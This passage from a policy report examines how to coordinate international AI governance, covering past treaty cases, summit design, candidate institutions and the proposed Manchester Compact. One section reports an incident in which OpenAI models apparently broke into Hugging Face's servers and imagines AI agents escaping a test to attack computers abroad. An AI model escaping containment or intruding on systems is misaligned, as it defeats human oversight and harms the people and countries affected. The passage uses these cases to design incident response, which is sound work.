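These cases are not a random sample, because people cite coordination efforts that are well known and achieved something, and few remember those that failed early. Comparisons within each case are a little more reliable, because many of the countries and institutions stay the same. The Copenhagen and Paris conferences had nearly the same participants, and the IAEA worked on nuclear security both during and after the summits. But several things changed at once in each comparison, so the comparisons can suggest causes but not prove them.

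The climate case gives some support to the idea that two powers should bring their agreement to a wider forum early, but it matters more whether they are asking others to do something. The nuclear suppliers never needed the consent of all the IAEA's members, because they controlled the reactors and fuel they threatened to withhold. The leaders at Copenhagen wanted everyone's endorsement but had given most countries only a few hours to consider the agreement. By the same reasoning, Washington and Beijing could agree on how to test their own models without consulting anybody, but they would need a longer process to get 190 countries to adopt their definition of an AI incident.

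Permanent staff seem to keep routine work going, as the OECD's questionnaire for AI developers also suggests, but they are less able to create political will. The FSB kept its staff but lost momentum as memories of the financial crisis faded. The nuclear summits drew strong political attention but lost it when the leaders stopped meeting. Neither case shows how much permanent staff and political attention would achieve together in AI, which has not yet had a crisis of its own.

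The effect of losing a major power depends on how much of the problem it controls. The FSB could manage without Russia, whereas the nuclear summits suffered from its absence. Other countries stayed in the Paris Agreement when the United States left, but they cannot cut American emissions. AI is closer to the nuclear case because two countries have most of the computing power. Without the United States or China, a coordinating body could still meet and publish, but it could do little about the most advanced models.

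None of the coordinators could force a major power to comply, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a stronger body would have done better or whether governments would have refused to create one.

### Where AI differs

Private companies build the most advanced AI models, and governments often know less about them than the developers do. Banks are private too, but they need a licence to operate, and supervisors can demand their records or close them. Most AI officials have no comparable powers. A few states also have much larger stakes in AI than the rest. Cihon and colleagues cite research showing that central institutions for a new technology are harder to negotiate when stakes are that uneven, or when companies know far more than governments.

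This difference could shrink. Bank supervisors also missed a great deal before 2008, and governments gave them stronger powers afterwards. An AI disaster might lead governments to strengthen AI oversight in the same way, but only after serious harm.

AI also changes much faster than the subjects of the earlier talks. Six years passed between the Copenhagen and Paris climate conferences. At the pace the UN panel estimates, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle would double at least ten times in six years. The loss-absorbing standard for banks took thirteen years, from the G20's first request in 2009 to the full minimum in 2022. Banks were still recognisably the same kind of institution by then, but a test designed for today's AI models may be useless before a second country adopts it.

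The biggest difference is verification. New START inspectors could visit missile bases and count warheads. The IAEA can weigh uranium and detect traces of it in dust. Governments can estimate carbon emissions from fuel sales, and auditors can check how much debt a bank has issued. These methods have gaps, but the parties mostly agree on what to measure.

Governments have no settled way to verify a promise about AI. A model is a set of files, so a developer can copy it without anything going missing. To limit dangerous training, a government would have to distinguish it from ordinary training on the same machines. Even cooperating testing institutes got different scores from the same model when their methods differed slightly. Chips and data centres are easier to count, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But developers keep finding ways to get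 more from the same chips, so a limit on hardware would gradually allow more powerful models unless somebody kept lowering it.

For now, governments could copy the FSB's published reviews more easily than the IAEA's inspections. Reviews can show whether a country has passed a rule or set up a testing office, but they would not catch a government or developer determined to hide a model.

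## How would the coordinating role be designed?

Velasco and colleagues published the most detailed design for coordinating AI talks in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit. Their design covers only the AI summit series, so it would need additions to link the summits to the US-Chinese talks and the UN Dialogue.

### The Oxford Martin proposal

The thirty authors include several scholars of international institutions, researchers from Beijing and Shanghai, and Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit. Two of the authors worked for Google DeepMind, which would probably get a seat under the plan. Not all the authors agreed with every recommendation.

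At each summit, the core tier would negotiate on advanced AI and issue any political declaration, while the open tier would discuss AI in the public interest. Core members would also choose the hosts. The summit would rotate between regions, and core members in the next region would bid to host it two years in advance. The previous, current and next hosts would form a troika so that work continued when the host changed. A steering committee of core members would maintain a multi-year plan and set the core tier's agenda, while the host would set the open tier's.

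This could have helped in Paris, where governments failed to produce the risk thresholds they had promised at Seoul. Under the proposed system, France could still have held its sessions on culture and work, but the thresholds would have stayed on the core tier's agenda, and a secretariat could have asked each government for its proposal beforehand. The governments might still have failed to agree, but dropping the subject would have been harder.

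The table shows the main choices and the alternatives that Velasco and colleagues rejected.

| Decision | Recommended | Rejected | Reasons for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Bids from core members, with regions taking turns | Fixed rotation; joint hosts | A country's turn may come before it is ready; joint hosts may disagree and get stuck |
| Participation | Core tier and open tier | Host chooses everyone; members only; all states in one forum | Guests change with the host; a closed group looks elitist; agreement among all states is slow and weak |
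| Agenda | Three successive hosts plan together, guided by the steering committee | Host alone; separate workstreams | A new host can neglect earlier work; workstreams can lose touch with each other |
| Secretariat | Small lasting team, plus staff from the host | Host's staff only; independent permanent secretariat | Records and experience disappear; an independent office takes long negotiations and more money |
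| Frequency | Yearly summit with a technical meeting in between | Summit every six months; yearly summit with online meetings and working groups | Six months leaves little time to carry out promises; working groups may react too slowly |

An independent secretariat would keep the best records and could help resist pressure from powerful members. But governments might distrust whichever organisation housed it. The OECD, for example, has the staff, but China is not a member. Velasco and colleagues therefore prefer to start with a small team and enlarge it if governments find it useful. Governments usually create an organisation by treaty and then let its secretariat arrange the meetings, as they did for climate talks. With AI, the meetings came first. This lets governments find out what help they need before they pay for it, although they may face harder negotiations later if they want something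 more formal.

The division of power between the committee and the host is unclear. The committee sets the core tier's agenda, but each host keeps final authority over what its summit produces. If the committee wanted to negotiate risk thresholds and the host preferred a declaration on jobs, each could claim to be in charge.

Joint planning also suits AI summits less well than it suits the European Union, where the idea comes from. In the EU, three governments that each hold the presidency for six months agree on an 18-month programme. AI summits now take place about once a year, so three hosts would have to plan for about three years. Velasco and colleagues want the committee to update its plan regularly, and this will be essential for choosing topics. Hosts could more safely fix dates, handover procedures and reporting deadlines three years ahead.

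### What have the summits adopted?

Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to name the next three hosts within six months. A little over a year later, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Switzerland announced that it would host in 2027, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

These hosts already have some of the contacts that a troika would need. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026) said that Switzerland prepared its offer in close collaboration with India and plans to work with the Emirates too. But in a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that hosts still drove the agenda and that the secretariat was still improvised. They again called for two tiers, a more durable secretariat, joint agenda-setting and technical meetings.

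Participation has moved away from the proposed small core group. Delegates from more than 100 countries attended the New Delhi summit, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). France set up a steering committee for the Paris summit, but unlike the proposed group, it also included members from outside government. Centre for Communication Governance's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* describes the committee's impact as variable and access to the main summit as restricted.

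The Swiss department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations for the Geneva summit, with help from the foreign and economic departments, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). These officials will know best what governments promised there, but most of them will probably return to other work after June 2027.

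Under the Oxford Martin rules, Switzerland could not have hosted, because only core members may bid and it is not among the 16 countries and institutions suggested for the core tier. Excluding it would be strange, since Velasco and colleagues also recommend neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to attend, and few countries fit that description better. Governments could avoid the problem by letting any country bid but only core members vote.

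### Extending the design to all three tracks

Velasco and colleagues would have the summits align their schedules and share information with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes. They don't propose a single office to serve all of them, or a link to the talks between Washington and Beijing.

The summits' steering committee could not take on the wider coordinating role. It would have authority over the summits because its members would run them. But the United States and China would not let it choose what they discuss with each other, and the 193 UN members would not let 16 participants set the topics for the UN Dialogue.

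A body for all three tracks could instead have a liaison group with no power over anyone's agenda. The summit troika might send three people, the UN Dialogue its two co-chairs, and the network of safety institutes one. The United States and China could each send an official from their bilateral talks. The eight members would compare plans a few times a year, and a small secretariat would prepare the papers.

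The G7, Pax Silica and WAICO would also have good reason to ask for places. In *Foundations for the Future*, a study of how to design AI institutions, Stix (2021) warns that a coordinator with more members may take longer to reach a common understanding before it can act. This matters less for a liaison group that only exchanges plans, since eleven people can easily comment on a calendar, than for one that has to agree on a text.

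### What could the coordinator do?

The table lists six possible tasks, from weakest to strongest. The staff numbers are rough estimates for an office that serves about a dozen forums.

| Task | Authority needed | Staff | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared calendar | None, if hosts cooperate | One person, part-time | Planned dates, places and topics |
| Register of commitments | Permission to ask for updates and publish them | 2–3 | Exact promises, deadlines and replies from whoever made them |
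| Common definitions | A mandate to write drafts, which each forum may adopt or reject | 3–5, with technical and legal training | Existing definitions and sample cases |
| Routing issues to forums | A right to propose, which each forum may refuse | 3–5, including experienced diplomats | Each forum's mandate, plans and unfinished work |
| Progress reports | A duty on members to answer, and a right to publish without their approval | 10–20 analysts | Laws, budgets and test records, some of them confidential |
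| Settling conflicts | A treaty, or consent in advance to accept rulings | A panel of experts, with lawyers | Full evidence from both sides |

A calendar is useful only if hosts send the office their proposed dates before confirming them. Otherwise the office will record clashes it could have prevented.

The register would meet a demand from organisations outside government. The *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, found clear frustration with summits that produce principles but don't carry them out. In *Reflections and Recommendations*, the Global Network Initiative likewise asks organisers to evaluate progress on past commitments when they announce new ones. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has already promised in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) to track what participants agreed at each summit.

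A non-profit can track these promises without any government's permission, because most of them are public. But a coordinating body with an official register could ask a government why it had missed a deadline, with some expectation of a reply, and could cover every forum instead of one summit series. The register should record what was promised, by whom, by when, and what would count as keeping the promise. The last column would be blank for many promises, which would be useful to know.

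The office could write common definitions by first testing the existing ones on sample cases. For example, it could send ten invented events to the OECD and the US and Chinese governments, and ask each which events count as serious incidents. It could then focus on the cases where the answers differed, which would probably be quicker than negotiating over wording from the start.

Routing issues to forums gives the coordinator more influence than its limited formal power implies. If it suggested that the UN discuss open-weight models and the G7 discuss chip security, it would affect who had a say in each. Stix also points out that when a coordinator looks for a common line, efforts that don't fit may lose support, while those with more resources can dominate it. A rich country can also take part in several coordination schemes at once, in case one fails. The coordinator should therefore publish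 its suggestions and let any country propose another forum.

Progress reports are a much bigger step than a register. The register might record that a government promised to open a testing institute by March and has not announced one. For a progress report, the office would have to judge whether a new institute with four employees and no access to models fulfilled the promise. Governments will dispute these judgements, so the office would need more staff, better evidence and legal or political protection.

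Few AI forums have binding rules that could conflict, so a panel to settle disputes would have little to do at present. The secretariat in the Oxford Martin proposal would manage the summits' logistics and communications and track their commitments, which roughly covers the first two tasks in the table.

An office for the first four tasks would need about a dozen people. At the Financial Stability Board's cost of about 380,000 Swiss francs per employee, it would cost 4.6 million francs a year, not counting rent. The Swiss government expects the main event in Geneva alone to cost around 6 million, so governments could afford the office.

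### How would it handle a serious incident?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an unknown but sophisticated agent had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* (2026) called the break-in the first publicly disclosed attack of its kind. The United States and China had not yet agreed on an incident channel.

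Suppose something similar happens in 2027. AI agents escape from a test at an American company and break into computers in several countries, including China and Brazil. By then, governments have set up the coordinating office and given it the first four tasks in the table. It must also publish accounts of serious incidents.

#### The urgent warning

The company tells the American government, and an American official has to decide whether to alert Beijing. Bessent proposed the system for incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The official may not yet know how serious this incident is.

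A useful alert would be short, giving the time of the break-in, the kind of computers affected, whether the agents are still active, and the name of someone to call. It would also say that the American government did not order the attack, because Chinese security staff might otherwise assume that an intrusion from American computers was deliberate. They may not believe the denial, but they are more likely to if it arrives before they find the intrusion themselves.

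The sender should mark the alert as provisional. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the companies had to correct parts of their early accounts in July, including the length of the attack and the role of outside parties. If Beijing treated every correction as proof of a lie, American officials would wait until they were certain, and the warning would come too late.

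The alert should leave out how the agents escaped, what else the model can do, and any unrepaired flaws. The coordinating office would not see the alert. But Brazil also needs to know that something has broken into its computers, so the American official would send the office a separate notice with advice on how to detect and stop the intrusion. The office would pass the notice on to Brazil and any other affected country. Brazil's government could forward the advice to its power companies and hospitals. The secure channels Sam Altman proposed would include such operators directly, according to Xinhua.

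A 1986 convention adopted after the Chernobyl disaster is a precedent for warning third countries. It requires a government to immediately notify, either directly or through the IAEA, any country that a nuclear accident may physically affect. For AI, governments could agree to send protective advice to countries with known victims within a set time, such as 24 hours after the bilateral alert. The sender could ask for more time if it gave a reason.

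The time limit would be hard to negotiate. A government that dislikes the limit can avoid it by not sending a bilateral alert, so a strict rule could leave both China and Brazil without a warning. It would be safer to start with a promise to send advice and add a fixed limit once officials had used the system.

#### Analysis among safety institutes

The company next gives its records to CAISI, the American testing institute, which removes customers' private data and any working attack methods. CAISI then describes the test conditions and the safeguards that failed to the other institutes in the network, which check whether other models behave the same way under similar conditions. If they find the problem in several models, developers should change how they test agents. If only one model has it, that model's developer owes a fuller explanation.

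The coordinating office could send the questions network members were trying to answer, and the findings CAISI had cleared for release, to Chinese evaluators, who are outside the network. The evaluators could run their own tests on Chinese models and return a summary. The office would need someone who understood both sets of methods, because it might otherwise present two incompatible scores as a disagreement about safety.

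If developers had to share full traces of their agents' actions, as Clément Delangue proposed, outsiders could find mistakes in a company's account. This is a strong argument when the company is investigating its own model. But the trace of a successful break-in is also partly a set of instructions for repeating it. A reasonable compromise would be to give full traces to a few trusted institutes and publish an edited version. The institutes could confirm that the company had not removed anything that was embarrassing but safe to publish.

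#### The public account

Within 30 days, the coordinating office sends an account to every UN member and publishes it at the same time. The account covers what happened, the confirmed damage, how to guard against a repeat, and what is still unknown. The office dates each version and lists the corrections, so a ministry that acted on the first version can see what has changed.

Before publication, the companies and governments involved have ten days to point out secrets. They can ask the office to remove a detail that would help an attacker, but they can't block the whole account or remove facts that are already public. The office marks each omission.

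| Stage | What the office passes on | What stays confidential | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | Protective advice for affected countries | The bilateral alert, the model's abilities and unrepaired flaws | The government that sends the alert |
| Technical analysis | Questions and cleared findings between the network and Chinese evaluators | Full traces, methods of attack and customers' data | The national institute, after consulting the company |
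| Public account | A dated account for every state | Details that would help an attacker | The coordinating office, after consulting those involved |

### How could the design fail?

#### The host or a funder takes control

A host that pays the staff, chooses the guests and writes the agenda can get its way without breaking any rules. Sponsors can gain influence too. Switzerland planned from an early stage to pay for its summit partly through sponsorship and contributions from third parties, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. It has since said that this money must not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results, ICTjournal reported. That is a good rule, but organisers who want a sponsor to return tend to accommodate its interests in the agenda without being asked.

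Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports that almost half the speakers at the ITU's AI for Good summit in 2025 came from technology companies, and that the organisers censored a critic, the researcher Abeba Birhane, on AI's effects on society. The censorship makes company influence over the event more of a concern, although the number of company speakers doesn't prove that companies controlled it, since they also build the technology.

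The coordinating office could draw on a common fund to which nobody contributed more than 20%. The fund would then need at least five contributors, and the office would publish what each one gave. Its core staff would keep their jobs when the host changed. However, the office might have to turn down a generous offer from one government while it looked for four other contributors. Hosts might also put less effort into a summit they controlled less. Velasco and colleagues attribute much of the early summits' success to leaders who used the event to win commitments.

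#### The core group ignores everyone else

If the core tier makes all the important decisions, countries in the open tier may find that their own meetings deal only with other matters. Something similar is already happening to civil society. According to Brookings, as the official summits narrow their focus, groups concerned with AI ethics and safety have made their own events outside the main programme more formal.

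Core members could promise to publish drafts of any decision that affects outsiders, allow 60 days for comments, and reply to the main objections in writing. Outsiders could then point out problems while there was still time to fix them. To save time, the core group could exempt emergencies and rules that apply only to its own developers.

This would add at least two months to many decisions. Publishing a draft also reveals where governments have compromised, which can make further compromise harder. The replies may be polite but empty, though the core group would at least have to give a reason that others could quote back at the next meeting.

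#### Leaks make the two powers stop talking

American and Chinese officials will say little if they expect their words to appear in a UN document. The safest arrangement is for the coordinating office never to receive the content of their alerts, so that it cannot leak them.

The office would still hold some sensitive material, such as notices meant for third countries. Computer security teams label such material with the Traffic Light Protocol. Only the named recipients may see material marked red. Recipients may share amber material within their organisation and with clients who need it, and green material within the wider professional community. Anyone may read material marked clear. The sender chooses the label, and nobody may relax it without the sender's consent.

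Staff who handle incidents should not also report on whether governments have kept their promises. American aviation uses a similar separation. Pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA rather than to the regulator that could suspend their licences, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. A government would likewise be more willing to report an incident if the report could not be used in an assessment of its record.

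Because of this separation, the office might publish a favourable report on a government's testing programme while its own incident staff knew of a serious failure. A government could also label something red because it was embarrassing. Each year, Washington and Beijing could announce that they had tested the channel and that it worked, without saying how often they had used it. This would offset these problems a little, although outsiders would have to take their word for it.

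#### The secretariat is too weak to matter

A small office that depends on goodwill may end up keeping a calendar that nobody uses. Starting small makes this more likely, because an office with few staff will produce few results, and governments that see few results have little reason to provide more staff.

Governments could fund the office for five years at a time and let it publish its register without anyone's approval. They could also let it put one item a year on each participating forum's agenda. The forum could reject the proposal but would have to explain why. With these powers, a staff of twelve could be useful even if it couldn't give anyone orders.

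Hosts would lose some freedom, and Velasco and colleagues caution that too many formal rules could discourage countries from taking part. Governments might also respond to a good register by making vaguer promises, because a promise such as "support for inclusive AI" can't be marked overdue. A more influential office is also a more attractive target for capture, so the limits on funding would have to be in place before the office gained the extra powers.

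Better rules would not help much if the major powers lost interest, because the office could not make the US or Chinese government respond to its letters about a missed deadline. Velasco and colleagues consider sustained political commitment more important than any particular design.

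## Which institution could take the coordinating role?

An office of about a dozen people doesn't need an organisation of its own. Governments could attach it to the UN, the OECD, the G20, the AI summits, the network of AI safety institutes or WAICO, or they could found a new body. They can compare these candidates by asking whether the United States and China both take part, whether other states would accept the institution in this role, whether it has technical staff, whether it can keep secrets and whether its mandate will last.

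The first question matters most because governments can pay for more staff, but money would not bring China into the OECD. Secrecy matters less than it seems, as long as the office never sees the alerts that the United States and China send each other.

### What have governments said about central coordination?

The United States has been the most outspoken opponent of global AI governance. On 25 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, speaking for the administration, told the Pax Silica summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The administration rejected what it called efforts to create a global governance framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 1 September a White House official said the United States would ask the G20 not to build any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026) noted in *The US will ask the G20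 not to build anything* that Washington wanted to stop other countries from setting up bodies that could write rules, instead of proposing rules it preferred.

Later that month Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) contrasted this even with Xi's position in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. American policy may be less settled than these statements suggest. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration was divided over AI at home while it asked the world to follow its lead.

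The American objection is to a body that writes rules, so it does not strictly apply to a modest coordinating office that keeps a shared calendar. But an American official could reasonably suspect that such an office would seek more powers later. The United States would probably find it easier to let an organisation it already belongs to take on extra work.

China wants more central coordination, preferably through the UN. At a G20 ministerial meeting on 1 and 2 September, its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, backed the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards. Jiang also repeated Xi's call in July for a global governance framework with broad consensus, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). But less than seven weeks earlier, China had signed the treaty creating WAICO, which is outside the UN, so it may not bring every issue to the UN.

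In Geneva in July, Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, Tanner and colleagues report. That is a narrower request than a coordinating body, and the UN panel can meet it without one. The EU also has a seat in the G7, the G20 and the testing network, so it loses less than most from having to follow several forums.

Developing countries have talked more about seats and resources than about coordination. In 2025 they sought more say over the UN panel. In Geneva in July 2026, neither they nor other governments settled which forum should coordinate the rules. They would probably judge a coordinator by whether it also brought them training or computing power.

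### How do the candidates compare?

| Candidate | US and China take part | Other states accept it | Technical staff | Keeps secrets | Lasting mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, though the US sent only an adviser | Yes | Borrowed | No | No: one more session |
| Permanent UN office | Partly: the US rejects a governing role | Yes | Few | Partly | Yes |
| Secretariat for the AI summits | Yes | Partly: hosts choose the guests | No | Untested | Partly: hosts known until 2028 |
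| OECD | No: China is not a member | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G20 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly: priorities change each year |
| Network of safety institutes | No: China is outside | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| WAICO | No: the US is outside | Partly | Not yet | Untested | Partly: few ratifications so far |
| New body | The US opposes one | Depends on its members | Must recruit | Depends on its design | Depends on its founders |

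The ratings are judgements, and several could go the other way.

The Global Dialogue's most obvious weakness is its short mandate, which the appointment of new co-chairs in October 2026 did not extend. Unless governments renew the mandate in September 2027, a coordinator attached to the Dialogue could lose its host within months of starting work.

A permanent UN office, such as that of the technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, would not have this problem. It might also keep secrets better than the UN's reputation suggests. The IAEA, which is part of the wider UN system, protects confidential details of nuclear sites by limiting which staff can see them. An AI office could do the same, though it would take years to earn the same trust. It would also start under a new Secretary-General, who may have other priorities.

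The OECD does well on everything except that China is not a member. China's absence may not matter for a register of promises by companies that already report to the OECD, but it matters a great deal for a definition of an AI incident that China is supposed to use.

The G20 and the AI summits both bring the United States and China together, and neither has permanent staff. One advantage of the G20 is that its leaders meet every year, whatever the host thinks of AI. It can also agree on texts about the technology. At their September meeting in North Carolina, G20 ministers adopted a consensus statement on six subjects, including technical standards, intellectual property and supply chains. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that achieving consensus in the G20 "is no small feat".

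The ministers endorsed investment in research and the adoption of trusted technology, which most of their governments wanted anyway. Agreeing on limits would be harder. Any G20 member can also hold up a decision it dislikes, so including both powers gives each a way to block a secretariat. Most UN members have no G20 seat of their own, although the African Union and the EU represent many of them.

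The network of safety institutes has the specialists a coordinator would need, but its ten members cannot represent the countries outside it. Participants in the Brookings dialogue of July 2026 generally wanted independent evaluators as well as the government institutes. WAICO has a treaty and far more members than the network, but no record of technical work, and the United States is as unlikely to follow its lead as China is to follow the OECD's.

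### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit in December 2026. It will host the leaders on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker and said it would use the year to broker a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

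On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for the agreement, which he wants to call the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
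- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Before the Miami summit, Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute had just warned him in a letter that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain.

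According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the principles should be "the start of a conversation about global guardrails", and that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom. He also suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories.

#### How have others responded?

Burnham said some people at the leading laboratories had told him that governments needed to intervene. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would accept them. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its work. As this example shows, the third principle leaves open whether independent experts who check a developer's safety measures can tell anyone what they find.

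Foreign governments may be harder to persuade. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, reported on 4 December that Burnham would have to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. It also cited internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

The first and last principles should be the easiest to agree on. Xi has already said that AI should remain under human control, and no government favours giving it to criminals. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic support incident reporting, and the United States and China have accepted it between themselves. Independent checks are the most difficult, because the American executive order of June 2026 made early access to models voluntary and ruled out licences. Leaders could therefore sign a compact in Manchester that kept the first and last principles but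 only encouraged incident reporting and independent checks.

Enikos' headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Britain could get stricter wording from such a coalition, but would lose the main advantage of the G20, which includes the United States and China. An agreement without them would cover the countries that least need persuading.

#### What has Britain left undecided?

Burnham has not named an organisation to run the compact. He has also not said whether governments would make a declaration or specific commitments, whether countries outside the G20 could join, who would receive incident reports, or who would choose the independent experts.

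The AI Security Institute could do some of this work at first. It has technical staff and experience handling sensitive information, and Britain already coordinates the testing network. But it belongs to one government, and Chinese officials would have reason to hesitate before sending it details of a failure. Its leading role would also be harder to justify once the presidency passed to South Korea, which is due to hold it in 2028. Because South Korea hosted the Seoul AI summit, it would be a sympathetic successor, and the two governments could plan the follow-up together before Manchester.

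In 2027 the UN Dialogue meets in May, the AI summit takes place in Geneva in June, the UN reviews its digital compact in September, and the leaders meet in Manchester in November. Governments could end up discussing a different draft on incident reporting at each meeting. Alternatively, Britain could circulate one draft early in the year and use the first three meetings to collect objections. If the institute publishes its standards on schedule, other countries will have about eleven months to respond, roughly as long as they had between the American-Chinese climate announcement and the Paris conference.

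### Proposals for new machinery

Researchers and companies have proposed other arrangements. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new bodies. It separately mentions a G20 "Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" as a way to adapt an existing institution. Officials from member governments could sit on such a committee without a treaty, and it could report directly to leaders. It would still need staff and the consent of every G20 member, and one member asked the others in September not to build anything new.

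#### The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has a more detailed plan. Its paper *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* proposes a forum, built on the G20, that would write non-binding standards for national regulators to apply if they chose. The forum would address three concerns: criminals and terrorists who misuse generative AI, serious harm to society such as discrimination, and uses that interfere with other states, such as foreign influence operations.

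Any country that is home to a developer with more than a certain amount of computing power could join as a founding member, even if it did not belong to the G20. The developers would also be full voting members. Governments together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each government's share would depend on how many qualifying developers its country had, with a minimum of one vote.

Suppose, for example, that the members are the 19 countries of the G20 and the United Arab Emirates, and that 12 American, 6 Chinese, 1 French and 1 Emirati developers qualify. Before scaling, the American government would have 12 votes, the Chinese government 6 and the other 18 governments one each.

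| | Government's share of all votes | Its companies' share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 20% | 42% |
| China | 11% | 10% | 21% |
| The other 18 countries | 33% | 3% | 37% |

No country has a majority, even counting its companies, so the United States would need partners. But China would have half the American total, and it would be unlikely to accept that while it has an equal vote at the UN and hosts its own organisation. The formula also favours countries with more qualifying companies, so the American total would rise if an American company split into two and both halves still qualified.

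SCSP wanted China included partly to stop it from rallying other countries behind rival rules. The founding of WAICO later showed that this danger was real. But China already belonged to the UN and the G20 when it proposed WAICO, so membership in one forum evidently does not stop a government from building another.

To encourage compliance, members would review each other's regulators, much as members of the Financial Stability Board do. SCSP expects companies and investors to avoid countries that do badly in these reviews. That would be a serious threat to a small country that wants foreign investment, but much less of one to the United States or China, because investors interested in advanced AI have few other places to go.

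Companies would pay a minority of the costs, and SCSP recognises that heavier private funding could look like capture. Giving companies votes raises the same suspicion, because developers in a forum that wrote safety standards would be voting on rules for themselves. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped launch in July 2026, brings heads of state and technology executives together but avoids this difficulty because it focuses on extending access to people who are still offline.

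#### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a global effort led by the United States. It asked the American government to use existing organisations such as CAISI, the American testing institute, and to work with other countries to "develop global technical standards for frontier AI". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reports that the standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) describes the plan as a coalition.

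Relying on CAISI would partly answer the White House's objection to new institutions, and CAISI's staff already test advanced models. The difficulty is China's role, and Gizmodo asked whether Beijing would be happy to let the United States define global standards. Even if Washington offered China membership, the two governments would have to agree on who chairs the meetings, who chooses the tests and where the results are kept. Three weeks earlier, China had called for the UN to be the main channel for standards, which suggests that it would disagree with Washington on these points. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because it would have to follow the standards and might prefer its own government to lead the drafting.

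### Could two institutions share the role?

Since every candidate has a serious weakness, governments could divide the work. The UN could invite the participants, keep the calendar and publish the register of promises. These tasks need wide acceptance but no access to secret information. A separate technical secretariat, perhaps at the OECD, could draft definitions and analyse incidents with help from the safety institutes.

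Two offices can share the coordinating role and still avoid having two registers or two definitions, as long as each task belongs to only one of them. They would have one extra relationship to manage, which is little work compared with managing the dozens of links between separate forums.

The division would fail if the offices disagreed about where technical work ends and politics begins. Suppose the secretariat defines an incident to include any escape from a test environment, and governments at the UN then limit the definition to escapes that cause damage. The secretariat's members might keep the original, and there would again be two definitions. One solution would be to let the UN accept a draft or return it with reasons, but not rewrite it. Governments would give up some control in exchange for consistency, and some would refuse.

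If one body convenes governments and another does the technical work, countries that feel they have too little say in the second may set up a competing forum. This happened in tax policy. In 2013 the G20 backed an OECD plan to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to avoid tax. The OECD opened the work to non-members in 2016, and more than 140 countries and territories have since joined, including China. So the OECD can run a project that extends well beyond its members. But many developing countries felt that rich ones still dominated it, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly voted, on an African proposal, to start work on a separate tax convention. The United States left those negotiations in 2025.

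An AI secretariat could reduce this risk by taking staff from American, Chinese and other countries' institutes from the start. It could also let countries outside the OECD help choose its director and approve its programme, instead of inviting them to join after the founders have made the main decisions. American and Chinese staff could test a definition on invented incidents without sharing their governments' secrets.

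The UN's half of the arrangement would still need a lasting mandate. If governments let the Dialogue lapse in September 2027, the technical secretariat would keep producing drafts, but nobody would present them to the wider membership. Governments could keep the arrangement running without the Dialogue by naming a permanent UN office as the convener.
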